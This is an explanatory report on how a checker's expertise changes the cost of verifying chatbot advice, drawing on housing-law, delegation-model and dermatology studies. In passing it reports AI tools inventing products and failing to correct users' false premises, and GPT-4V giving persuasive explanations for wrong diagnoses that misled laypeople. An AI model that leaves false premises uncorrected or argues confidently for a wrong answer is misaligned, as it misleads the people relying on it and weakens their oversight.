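# How the cost of checking AI advice depends on the checker's expertise

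## What checking AI advice involves

Checking AI advice means trying to find out whether it is right before acting on it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about law, medicine, tax and programming for both professionals and the general public, and their makers ask users to check the answers. When the British consumer organisation Which? published the mistakes it had found in a September 2025 test of six AI tools, Google pointed to Gemini's built-in reminders to double-check answers, and Microsoft said it encourages people to verify Copilot's output.

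How much work it takes to check AI advice depends on who checks it. A housing lawyer may see at a glance that a sentence about eviction is wrong, while a tenant could spend an evening on it and still be unsure. In this report, a layperson knows nothing about the field the advice concerns, a trainee is learning it, a generalist has a working knowledge of it, and a specialist knows it deeply.

### The four steps of a check

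A checker notices that something may be wrong, finds evidence, judges the answer against that evidence, and repairs or replaces the answer if it fails. Someone who looks up every answer doesn't need to notice a problem first, but few people have the time to do that.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, similarly separates monitoring a system from intervening to stop, override or change what it does. In this framework, monitoring can succeed only if the person has access to the relevant cues and can recognise them. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, divides the verification of a scientific paper into identifying the claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering unstated assumptions, and testing whether the evidence supports the claim. Ma adds that every new reader has to repeat this work. A chatbot's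 answer usually has only one reader, so there is no earlier reader's check to draw on.

Suppose a tenant in England moved into a flat on 1 July 2026. In December the landlord, who lives elsewhere, says he wants to sell. The tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give, and it answers two months. The rules that apply are those in force in England since 1 May 2026.

A tenant who is a layperson may well not check the answer at all, because two months is a plausible figure and nothing in the answer looks odd. A more careful tenant might open the government's guide *Assured periodic tenancies*, which gives the notice period as "usually at least 2 months, but can be up to 4 months", so the answer appears correct. Another official page for tenants, *Grounds for possession* (2026), gives the period as "usually 4 months". Both summaries are defensible, because the period depends on the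 landlord's legal reason for ending the tenancy, which lawyers call the ground. A tenant who does not know this has two government pages that seem to disagree and cannot tell which to follow. A third page, *Giving notice to evict tenants*, would help, because it gives the period as usually four months for a tenant who has done nothing wrong and notes that it may be shorter for one at fault. A tenant who gets this far changes "two" to "four", but the corrected answer is still wrong.

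A housing lawyer doubts the answer before opening any source. It gives one notice period without naming a ground, so it cannot be complete, and the lawyer recognises the number. Until 30 April 2026 landlords could serve a "no-fault" notice under section 21 of the old law, which for most tenancies meant two months' notice, according to MyLawyer's *Renters' Rights Act (England)*. The lawyer turns to the government's guidance for landlords, also called *Grounds for possession*, where the periods range from none for antisocial behaviour to four weeks for rent arrears and four months for a sale. Then the lawyer asks when the tenancy began. Shelter's *Possession when a landlord wants to sell or move in* explains that a notice based on a sale cannot normally expire during the first 12 months of a tenancy, so a notice served in December cannot expire in April and has to run until July 2027.

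The lawyer's replacement answer also covers points the tenant never asked about. The tenant does not have to leave when the notice expires, because the landlord must then apply to a court. According to Shelter's *Section 8 notices*, the notice must be on the prescribed form, quote the ground in full and explain how it applies, or a court can dismiss the claim. All of this information is public. The 12-month rule appears on one of the pages the tenant might have opened, but it helps only a reader who connects it with the sale and the move-in date.

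When errors are hard to repair, people may put less effort into the earlier steps of checking. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A tenant who could not write a better answer has even less reason to look for faults in the AI's.

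### What a checker can use as evidence

A checker can use four kinds of evidence: their own judgement, a source, a recalculation and a test run. The lawyer's suspicion of a bare "two months" was a judgement, and the list of grounds was a source. In a recalculation, the checker works out the answer again from the rule and the facts. According to *Form 3A Guidance for tenants*, the official notes to the notice form, the four months begin on the date of service, so for a notice served on 10 December they end on 9 April. A tenant who has the right rule can work this out as well as any lawyer.

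A test run means trying the advice and watching what happens. Programmers can do this in seconds, but the tenant could do it only by staying in the flat and waiting for a court to decide.

These kinds of evidence require different amounts of knowledge. Judgement depends almost entirely on what the checker knows. Choosing and reading a source takes some knowledge, as the two government pages show, and a recalculation has to start from the right rule and the right inputs. A test run requires the least knowledge, provided that anybody can see the failure.

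### Kinds of error

AI tools sometimes invent things. In a later test, Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 money questions, and ChatGPT named a savings product that did not exist. A layperson has a fair chance of catching this kind of error, because they can search for the name.

Other errors come from real rules that are out of date or don't apply to the case. In the same test, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and ChatGPT and Gemini answered a question about travel insurance with a rule irrelevant to British customers. The "two months" in the example is the same kind of error, because it correctly states a law that has been repealed. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates three properties of a citation that a casual check does not distinguish: whether the source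 can be found, whether it applies to the case, and whether it supports the claim. Anyone can check the first, but checking the other two takes some knowledge of the field.

Liang and colleagues also measured how often a model reaches the right conclusion without good support. They wrote 2,000 questions about tenancies in New South Wales and had two legal experts mark a model's answers to 300 of them. Without safeguards, 82.3% of the answers reached the expected conclusion, but only 58.7% also met the experts' criteria for evidence and for whether to answer, ask for a missing fact or decline. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one from 2024, so the percentages don't show how current systems would perform. The gap still matters for checking, because a conclusion may be right even when the person checking it finds that a citation does not hold up.

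An answer can also follow correctly from a wrong fact that the user supplied. In its 2025 test, Which? asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance" (an ISA is a British tax-free savings account). The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot did not correct the figure and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. In the housing example, the wrong fact could be the word "tenant". A person who calls himself a tenant but shares a kitchen with the landlord is probably a lodger. According to the government's page *Your lodger's tenancy type*, he would then be entitled only to "reasonable notice", usually one rental period, with no court involved. Checking the chatbot's reasoning would not reveal this, because the error is in his question.

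Omissions are the hardest errors for a layperson to catch. Every other kind of error leaves something in the conversation to look up, such as a name, number, citation or premise. When an answer leaves something out, a layperson can verify that every sentence is true and still come away with bad advice. To notice the omission, the checker must already have an idea of what a full answer contains, which is a large part of what a specialist has learned.

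Loc (2026), in *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice*, reports that the estate agency 1st Avenue asked three AI tools what to look for when renting a flat. Only Claude mentioned gas and electrical safety documents, and only ChatGPT mentioned pests. The agency's branch manager remarked that a renter who had asked one tool would not necessarily know what was missing. The agency asked only one question and has an interest in the subject, so the test cannot show how common omissions are. It does suggest that renters could catch some omissions by comparing answers from two tools, though not the points that both leave out.

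Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, describes a real client of a university housing clinic who arrived with nine legal grounds for a claim, visibly shaped by AI. The issues were real and the structure was logical, but after the clinic had worked through the case, only one of the nine claims was still feasible. This is a single case, told by a law student who took part, but in it the client could assemble the claims without being able to tell which of them the law would support.

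### Counting what a check catches

Checkers can be compared using a few measures. The error rate is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong. The hit rate is the share of those wrong answers that the checker recognises as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. A surviving error is a wrong answer that passes the check and somebody then acts on.

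The counts below are invented. A layperson and a lawyer each check the same 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and they act on every answer they accept.

| | Layperson rejects | Layperson accepts | Lawyer rejects | Lawyer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong answers | 6 | 14 | 18 | 2 |
| 80 right answers | 8 | 72 | 4 | 76 |

The error rate is 20% for both because it is the AI's error rate. The layperson's hit rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%, and the lawyer's is 90%. Their false-alarm rates are 10% and 5%. The layperson misses 14 errors and the lawyer misses two. Of the 86 answers the layperson accepts, 14 are wrong, so checking reduces the risk only from 20% to about 16%. The layperson also rejects more right answers than wrong ones.

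A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, addresses this with a measure from signal detection theory, the study of how people tell signals from noise. The measure is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is zero for anyone who rejects right and wrong answers equally often, no matter how many answers they reject. It is about 0.8 for the layperson in the table and about 2.9 for the lawyer.

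Reading the definitions first helps readers of the original studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, the hit rate is the share of correct AI advice that people accept, and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice.

Deference means following the AI's answer whether or not it is right. Someone who defers completely has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, and catches none of the AI's errors. Automation bias is a narrower term, which Bengio and colleagues define as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The tenant who accepts "two months" because they have seen nothing that contradicts it is deferring, but has not discounted any information. A tenant who reads "usually 4 months" on a government page and trusts the chatbot anyway is more likely to be showing automation bias. The two tenants look the same in the table,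 but they need different help because the first lacks the evidence that the second has and sets aside.

### Three things called expertise

The lawyer and the tenant in the housing example differ in their knowledge of the field. A checker who knows the field knows what to suspect, which source governs the case, and what a complete answer should contain.

Checking also requires access to sources and tools. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 43.1% of those they could classify reported infrastructure burdens such as expensive mobile data and unreliable connections. Drawing on earlier research, they add that paywalled journals and a scarcity of local reference works also make answers slower and harder to verify. A Nigerian specialist may know which article would settle a question but be unable to open it. Access explains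 almost nothing in the English example, because the decisive pages are free to everyone.

Familiarity with AI systems means knowing how they tend to fail and how to get better answers from them. Which? gives consumers this kind of advice when it tells them to name the country whose rules they mean, switch on web search, ask for the sources, and try a second tool. A software engineer with no legal training might well guess that a chatbot would present a law repealed a few months earlier as current, and would turn on web search. But the search could then return the government page with "usually at least 2 months" on it, leaving the engineer in the same position as the tenant. A lawyer new to chatbots has the opposite weakness, and may not suspect that a well-formed citation could be invented.

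When a study compares professionals with members of the public, the two groups usually differ in training, access to sources such as subscription databases, and experience with the tool. If the professionals catch more errors, any of these differences may be the reason, unless the researchers gave both groups the same sources and the same practice.

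## How skill changes the cost of a check

A specialist usually checks an answer faster than a layperson and finds more of the errors. These two advantages multiply, so the difference in time spent per error found can be much larger than the difference in time spent per answer.

### Cost per caught error

Suppose a person spends t minutes checking each answer, the AI's error rate is e, and the person's hit rate is h. On average, a share e × h of the checks turns up an error. The checking time spent for each error found, or cost per caught error, is therefore

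t / (e × h)

The times and rates in this table are invented.

| | Time per check | Hit rate | Cost per caught error if 10% of answers are wrong | Cost per caught error if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 60 minutes | 30% | 2,000 minutes | 20,000 minutes |
| Specialist | 15 minutes | 80% | 188 minutes | 1,875 minutes |

The layperson takes four times as long to do each check and almost eleven times as long to find each error. At an error rate of 10%, the layperson spends more than 33 hours checking for each error found, and still misses seven out of ten wrong answers.

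Both costs rise tenfold when errors become ten times rarer, provided that the hit rates stay the same, but hit rates may fall when errors are rarer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. As cancerous cells became more common, the students missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, applies this effect to AI and argues that very accurate output can cost more to verify than less accurate output. If the specialist's hit rate fell from 80% to 50% at the lower error rate, the cost per caught error would be 3,000 minutes instead of 1,875.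 Sorting cell images is very different from checking advice, though, so the size of the effect on checking advice is unknown.

The time per check also depends on how much there is to read. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes that checking effort grows in proportion to the length of the output. In that model, a better AI reduces the effort per page, but twice as many pages still take twice as long.

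### What a suspicion is worth

If f is the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a rejected answer really is wrong:

(e × h) / (e × h + (1 − e) × f)

Suppose the layperson rejects 10% of right answers and the specialist 5%, and each checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The layperson rejects 30 wrong answers and 90 right ones, so a rejected answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. The specialist rejects 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so the chance is 64%. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the layperson rejects three wrong answers and 99 right ones, and the chance drops to 3%. For the specialist, it drops to 14%.

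This matters when a rejection leads to further expense. A layperson who took every rejected answer to a lawyer would pay for four consultations per confirmed error at the higher error rate and 34 at the lower one.

A rejection raises the odds that the answer is wrong by a factor of h/f, which is 3 for this layperson and 16 for this specialist. Real professionals can be closer to the layperson. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and rejected 10% of correct outputs, a ratio of 4.4. If one output in ten were wrong, only about a third of the outputs they rejected would actually be wrong.

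### How long to check

People can choose how long to check, and whether to use the AI in the first place. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model both choices. A worker either does a task by hand or delegates it to an AI. After delegating, the worker can put effort s into checking the output, from 0 for no check to 1 for the most thorough check possible. If the output contains an error, the probability of detecting it is

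φ(s) = 1 − exp(−αs)

where α is the worker's checking ability. A higher α means that the hit rate rises faster with effort. For everyone, each additional bit of effort finds less than the one before.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same curve, measured in minutes, and traces it to Koopman's search theory of the 1940s. The curve describes someone who searches steadily with no idea where the target is. Fitted to the invented figures above, it gives an average time to find an error of 168 minutes for the layperson and about nine for the specialist. To match the specialist's 80% hit rate, the layperson would have to spend four and a half hours on each answer.

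The curve also shows why nobody should aim only to minimise the checking time per caught error. If the specialist cut the check from 15 minutes to three, the time per caught error would fall from 188 minutes to about 109, because the first minutes are the most productive, but the hit rate would fall to 28%.

### Three ways of working, and the jumps between them

In Huang and colleagues' model, the AI succeeds at a task with probability p_a and the worker with probability p_w. Doing the task by hand takes the worker C_w in time and effort, while the model assumes the AI's work takes none. The worker gains b from a success and loses ℓ from a failure, so a success leaves the worker b + ℓ better off than a failure. A worker who detects an error redoes the whole task by hand.

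A worker who weighs these costs and benefits correctly will settle into manual work, unchecked delegation or checked delegation. A small difference in ability can move a worker abruptly from one to another because every delegated task adds the same expected gain or loss. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating them all.

In the paper's illustrative example, the stakes b + ℓ are 14, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Suppose the worker is poor at checking, with α = 0.2. Delegating without a check saves the effort of doing the task but lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, which reduces the expected payoff by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4. If the effort is 1.3, the worker does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If it is 1.5, the worker delegates everything without checking and succeeds 65% of the time.

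A small increase in checking ability, α, can also change a worker's behavior abruptly. Suppose doing a task by hand and checking it at full effort each cost 1. A worker with α = 0.54 does every task by hand, but at α = 0.55 the same worker delegates every task and checks each one as thoroughly as possible.

A better AI can even make the results worse. Suppose its success rate rises from 65% to 70%. The worker with α = 0.2 and a manual cost of 1 used to work by hand, but delegating without checking now loses only 0.7 and saves 1. The worker switches, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%. The saved effort still leaves the worker better off, but an employer or client who loses more from a failure may not be. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation, and it can happen without automation bias or mistaken beliefs about the AI.

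The jumps would probably be less sharp in practice. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that grows with the square of the share of work delegated, a band of partial delegation appeared between manual work and full delegation. Letting tasks vary in difficulty also blurred the boundaries. The regions where delegation lowers quality remained in both cases.

### The lowest ability at which checking pays

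Once someone has delegated a task, the model gives a minimum checking ability below which it isn't worth checking at all. Let a check cost c × s. For a small amount of effort, the probability of detecting an error that is present is close to αs, so the probability that the AI has made an error and the worker finds it is (1 − p_a) × αs. Finding an error is worth (b + ℓ)p_w − C_w, which is the value of the chance that the worker gets it right, minus the cost of redoing the task. The first bit of checking therefore pays if

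α > c / [(1 − p_a)((b + ℓ)p_w − C_w)]

Returns to effort diminish, so if the first bit of effort isn't worthwhile, further effort won't be either. The table uses b + ℓ = 14, C_w = 2.5 and c = 1. Its last column gives the hit rate that a person with the minimum ability would reach at full effort.

| AI's success rate | Person's success rate when redoing the task | Minimum checking ability α | Hit rate at full effort |
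|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 75% | 0.36 | 30% |
| 95% | 75% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 65% | 20% | 9.5 | over 99.9% |

Better AI makes checking worthwhile for fewer people. When the AI is right 65% of the time, anyone who could catch at least 30% of its errors at full effort should do some checking. When it is right 95% of the time, only someone who could catch at least 92% should. People who stop checking get fewer errors from the more accurate AI, but they catch none of them. Higher stakes make checking worthwhile for more people. If b + ℓ were 140 instead of 14, the minimum skill at which checking is worthwhile at 95% accuracy would fall from 2.5 to about 0.2.

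*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if employers base pay only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping staff checking grows without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy. When the AI is nearly perfect, careful and careless workers produce nearly the same results, so accuracy-based pay hardly rewards care.

In the last row of the table, the AI is no better than in the first, but the person succeeds at the task only 20% of the time. Redoing it is worth 14 × 0.2 − 2.5 = 0.3, compared with 8 for the person who succeeds 75% of the time. Someone who usually fails at the task gains little from finding an error, however good they are at finding them. If their success rate were below about 18%, redoing the task would not be worth the effort, and no level of checking ability would make checking worthwhile.

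These numbers are only illustrations. In their charts, Huang and colleagues use a detection curve that rises twice as steeply at the start, which would halve every minimum in the table. They also consider only workers who would benefit from doing the task unaided. The person in the last row would not, so that row applies their formula beyond the cases they study.

Lijo's version of the model gives a similar threshold in terms of the AI's error rate. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error, c is now the time lost to an error that survives, and R is the time needed to repair one that the checker finds. In Lijo's example, a surviving error wastes ten hours and a repair takes ten minutes. With these values, the specialist from the first table should check whenever the AI is wrong more than 1.6% of the time, and the layperson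 only when it is wrong more than 28% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, the specialist should spend about 17 minutes on each answer and the layperson none. This comparison understates the gap between them, because the layperson could rarely repair an answer in ten minutes. It also doesn't show whether using the AI saves time overall, which depends on how long the task takes without it.

### One clinician and 38 chest X-rays

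Huang and colleagues show how to estimate these quantities from real data, using one clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. They counted a reading as a success if it matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions. Over 38 cases, the clinician working alone succeeded in 44.7%, the AI in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output in 39.5%.

The model attributes the improvement over the AI alone to errors that the clinician detected and then corrected. The detection rate it implies is

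(0.395 − 0.368) / [(1 − 0.368) × 0.447] = 0.093

using unrounded success rates. On this reading, the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors, and the model places this clinician among those who should work by hand.

The estimate rests on only 38 cases. The difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case, and one more success would have doubled the detection rate. The estimate also excludes cases in which the clinician appeared to override a correct AI reading, about 4.9% of all cases, because the paper's model does not include false alarms. The clinician took longer on average with the AI than without it, so the calculation subtracts an estimate of the time spent on the interface. The paper presents the exercise as a way of mapping data to the model's parameters, "rather than an empirical validation of the model's causal claims".

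### The price of a specialist's time

A specialist's minutes usually cost more than a layperson's. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include this in their formula for the cost of verifying a task:

cost to verify = w(S) × t / S

Here S is the checker's experience, w(S) is the checker's wage, and t is how long it takes for a result to prove right or wrong, from milliseconds for an error in a program to years for an investment. Experienced checkers don't have to wait as long because they can predict the outcome, but they are paid more. If four times the experience cuts the wait to a quarter but commands eight times the wage, the cost of verification doubles. Catalini and colleagues call this a potential "verification cost disease". They expect it to lead firms to use AI on the tasks that need the most expertise, where human oversight is unaffordable.

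The formula leaves out the hit rate, so it can make a cheap check that finds few errors seem good value. Suppose the layperson in the first table values their time at £15 an hour and the specialist charges £200 an hour. If 10% of answers are wrong, each caught error costs the layperson £500 and the specialist's client £625. But the layperson still misses 70% of the errors. Matching the specialist's 80% hit rate would take the layperson four and a half hours per answer and raise the cost per caught error to about £850.

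### When people misjudge the error rate

The calculations so far apply to people who know how often the AI is wrong. Someone who believes it is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 65%, will use the wrong row of the table. Everyone with checking ability between 0.36 and 2.5 would then stop checking when they should continue. Huang and colleagues found that even a small overestimate, 70% instead of 65%, enlarged the region in which delegation lowers quality. Underestimating the AI led more people to work by hand, which reduced both the gains and the losses.

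Lijo finds that trusting the AI too much does more harm than trusting it too little. In the model, a person who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses, on each task, up to 6.7 times the average time needed to find an error, including the losses from errors that remain. A person who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses 1.4 times that average.

Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer checking short briefs of company figures, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked something up in every review and let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it didn't look anything up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer had been given explicit costs to weigh, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how people behave.

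Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which workers divide limited effort among several projects. Results improve as the AI gets better if workers judge it accurately, but if they overrate it, they can cut their effort so much that, over some range, results get worse as the AI improves.

Experience would correct such beliefs if people could recognise the errors, but laypeople learn little about the error rate from their own checks. With a hit rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the layperson rejects about 10% of answers when 1% are wrong and 12% when 10% are wrong. For the same increase in errors, the specialist's rejections rise from about 6% to 12.5%. Qi and Wang cite an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan, who show that people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they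 are.

### When a checker need not redo the task

In the main model, anyone who finds an error redoes the entire task alone. Huang and colleagues also let the worker reuse part of the AI's output, which cut the cost of redoing the task by a fifth, and their results hardly changed. This saving makes little difference for a worker who succeeds 75% of the time, whose minimum checking ability falls from 0.36 to 0.34, but it lowers the minimum from 9.5 to 3.6 for the person who succeeds 20% of the time. The assumption therefore matters most for people with little skill at the task.

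A layperson can also take a doubtful answer to a specialist. Suppose the specialist would get it right 95% of the time for a fee of 6, more than twice what it costs the layperson to try alone. Replacing the layperson's success rate and cost in the formula with the specialist's success rate and fee lowers the minimum from 9.5 to about 0.39. Finding errors is then worth almost as much to the layperson as to someone who can fix them, though the formula doesn't count fees wasted on false alarms.

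The model also counts acting on bad advice and doing nothing as failures, and assigns them the same loss. For a tenant deciding whether to move out, doing nothing may be much safer. A check that only persuades the tenant to wait can therefore be valuable even if the tenant never finds the right answer.

### Skill at finding different kinds of error

Lijo's AI reviewer was better at finding one kind of error than others, so a single number would not describe its checking ability well. In reviews that allowed it between one and nine lookups, where nine were enough to check every line, it caught 89% of figures taken from the wrong company, which left a visible duplicate in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of errors of other kinds.

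*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports further differences among AI models, and argues that verification ability depends on how much effort a check takes compared with solving the problem. In one task on DNA sequences, several models could tell valid answers from invalid ones even though they almost never produced a valid answer themselves. In people, the abilities to check and to produce answers probably tend to go together. For example, a housing lawyer is better than a tenant both at spotting a wrong notice period and at working out the right one.

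The detection curve also implies that anyone can find almost any error given enough time, which is doubtful for omissions because a layperson may not recognise them at all. If a layperson could never recognise half of the AI's errors, their hit rate would stay below 50% however long they checked, and the four and a half hours calculated earlier would not bring it to 80%.

How much detection rates differ between kinds of error may depend on who is checking. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI systems reviewing clinical notes were particularly bad at noticing omissions. It contrasts this with a study by Biro and colleagues of doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

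## Medicine: comparing the advice with one's own judgement

Doctors often check an AI's diagnosis against one they have already formed. The comparison takes seconds, and a mismatch is a reason to look again. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, Orson Xu of Columbia University says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind", whereas a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

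A patient who has no diagnosis of their own to compare with the AI's answer has to find a source, ask somebody, or decide whether the answer sounds right. Patients have some evidence that doctors lack, such as whether a mole has changed over the past year, but they may not know which of it matters.

### What a disagreement is worth

How well this comparison detects AI errors depends on how often the person's own diagnosis is right. If a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a photograph shows a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole, people disagree with a wrong AI answer only when they are right, and with a correct one only when they are wrong. Someone who is right a share q of the time therefore disagrees with a share q of the AI's wrong answers (the hit rate) and 1 − q of its correct answers (the false-alarm rate).

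Suppose the AI is wrong about one photograph in six. If a person who is right 70% of the time disagrees with it, Bayes' rule gives a 32% chance that the AI is wrong. If the person is right 90% of the time, the chance is 64%. On a question with two answers, one side of a disagreement must be right, so people should prefer their own answer only if they are more accurate than the AI. A less accurate person can still treat the disagreement as a reason to see a doctor, since missing a melanoma is much worse than wasting an appointment.

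When there are dozens of possible diagnoses, a person and an AI that are both wrong will seldom name the same disease, so even a person who knows very little will disagree with almost all of the AI's wrong answers. But a doctor whose own diagnosis is right only 11.5% of the time will also disagree with 88.5% of the AI's right answers, so for that doctor a disagreement is almost no evidence that the AI is wrong.

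These calculations assume that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. If the same cases are hard for both, they will sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and the comparison will not reveal the error.

### The skin-disease experiments

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how laypeople, medical students and doctors use AI advice about photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics.

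The 623 laypeople each classified 12 photographs as showing a melanoma or a mole. Beforehand they read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a list of warning signs such as asymmetry, an irregular border and several colours, and practised on two examples. The researchers selected the photographs so that, for every participant, the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

The 153 primary care physicians, who had been in practice for six years on average, had a harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed the three diagnoses they thought most likely, starting with the likeliest. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, and the rest showed one of 30 other common conditions. The AI was right about 79% of the time. A group of 320 medical students did the same task.

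Each participant received the AI's prediction in one of four forms:

- the prediction and a confidence score, with no explanation
- a heat map of the parts of the photograph that contributed most to the prediction
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images

A separate model made the diagnoses, and the researchers asked GPT-4V to explain them, whether they were right or wrong.

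The point at which participants saw the AI's prediction also varied. In the human-first order, they made their own diagnosis, saw the prediction, and could then change their diagnosis. In the AI-first order, they saw the photograph and the prediction together, made a diagnosis, and later reconsidered it with the prediction hidden.

### Laypeople followed the explanation

The laypeople's average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

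| Form of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they significantly widened the gap between right and wrong advice (p = 0.035). When Xu and colleagues tested the larger gain and the larger loss separately, neither difference was significant. The evidence that written explanations are worse than the other forms is therefore fairly weak, but the evidence that wrong advice misled laypeople is much stronger.

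The overall gain depends on how often the AI is right. If the changes in the last row stayed the same at other error rates, the gains and losses would cancel out when the AI was right about 61% of the time. The AI was right 83% of the time in the experiment, so laypeople would have scored 83% by accepting every prediction. They scored 76%, so by that measure they followed the AI too little. However, the measure gives equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm, which a patient would not consider equally bad.

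One example shows why checking the explanation did not help. The AI labelled an irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that the mole was asymmetrical, which was one of the warning signs in the tutorial. Participants who checked the explanation against the photograph and the tutorial's warning sign could have found that it matched both, but they lacked experience of harmless moles that look like this.

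The quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists rated for correctness and informativeness, made little difference to laypeople. When the prediction was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained 9 to 12 points more from a written explanation than from similar photographs or a heat map of equally low quality. When the prediction was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

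Xu and colleagues ran the experiments between March and September 2024 with GPT-4V, which is now an old model. They acknowledge that their instructions to the model may have produced a confident tone. A current model might generate a more persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis, or it might flag that the diagnosis doesn't fit the photograph.

Laypeople also struggle when they judge medical answers as a whole. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions, written either by doctors on an online health platform or by a language model. Physicians had sorted the AI's answers into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors', and they rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors'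 answers. On average, they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors'.

The physicians who sorted the answers could evidently see differences that the participants missed. But their judgements defined which answers counted as accurate, so the study has no independent measure of physicians' accuracy to compare with the participants'. The participants also rated the answers without looking anything up. The result therefore concerns the first step of a check, noticing that something may be wrong, and people who searched for each claim might have done better.

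### Why the physicians' scores barely fell

In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without AI. With the AI's help, this rose by 21.5 points, to about 33%. The prediction alone raised accuracy most, by 25.8 points, and the written explanation raised it least, by 17.7 points, although this difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, none of the four forms of help changed the physicians' accuracy much.

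Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the errors because of their expertise, but the physicians' low starting score suggests another explanation. Wrong advice can lower someone's score only by overturning a right answer, and the physicians started with few right answers. The laypeople started at about 70%, so their score could fall six times as far.

By a rough count, the physicians had only five or six right answers per form of help that a wrong AI prediction could have overturned. The before-and-after comparison uses the human-first order, so if the researchers split the physicians evenly, about 19 of them used each form of help in that order. Each saw two or three wrong predictions, which makes roughly 48 cases per form of help, and the physicians' unaided accuracy on such cases was 11.5%. The laypeople who read written explanations lost 21.1 points from a base of about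 70, or three in ten of their right answers, assuming that the photographs the AI got wrong were of average difficulty for them. If the physicians had been equally easy to mislead, each group of 19 would have lost about two right answers, a loss that could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

The scores also don't show whether the physicians followed the wrong advice. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis was misled, but their score stayed the same. One who recognised that the AI was wrong but couldn't name the right disease would have received no credit. In the laypeople's task, anyone who rejected a wrong answer automatically gave the right one, whereas the physicians also had to come up with the right diagnosis themselves.

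Some evidence suggests that physicians used the written explanations differently. Their confidence matched their accuracy better with these explanations than without any AI, even when the AI was wrong. This fits Xu's account of a doctor testing an explanation against existing knowledge, but it is far from showing that the doctors caught the errors.

### The medical students

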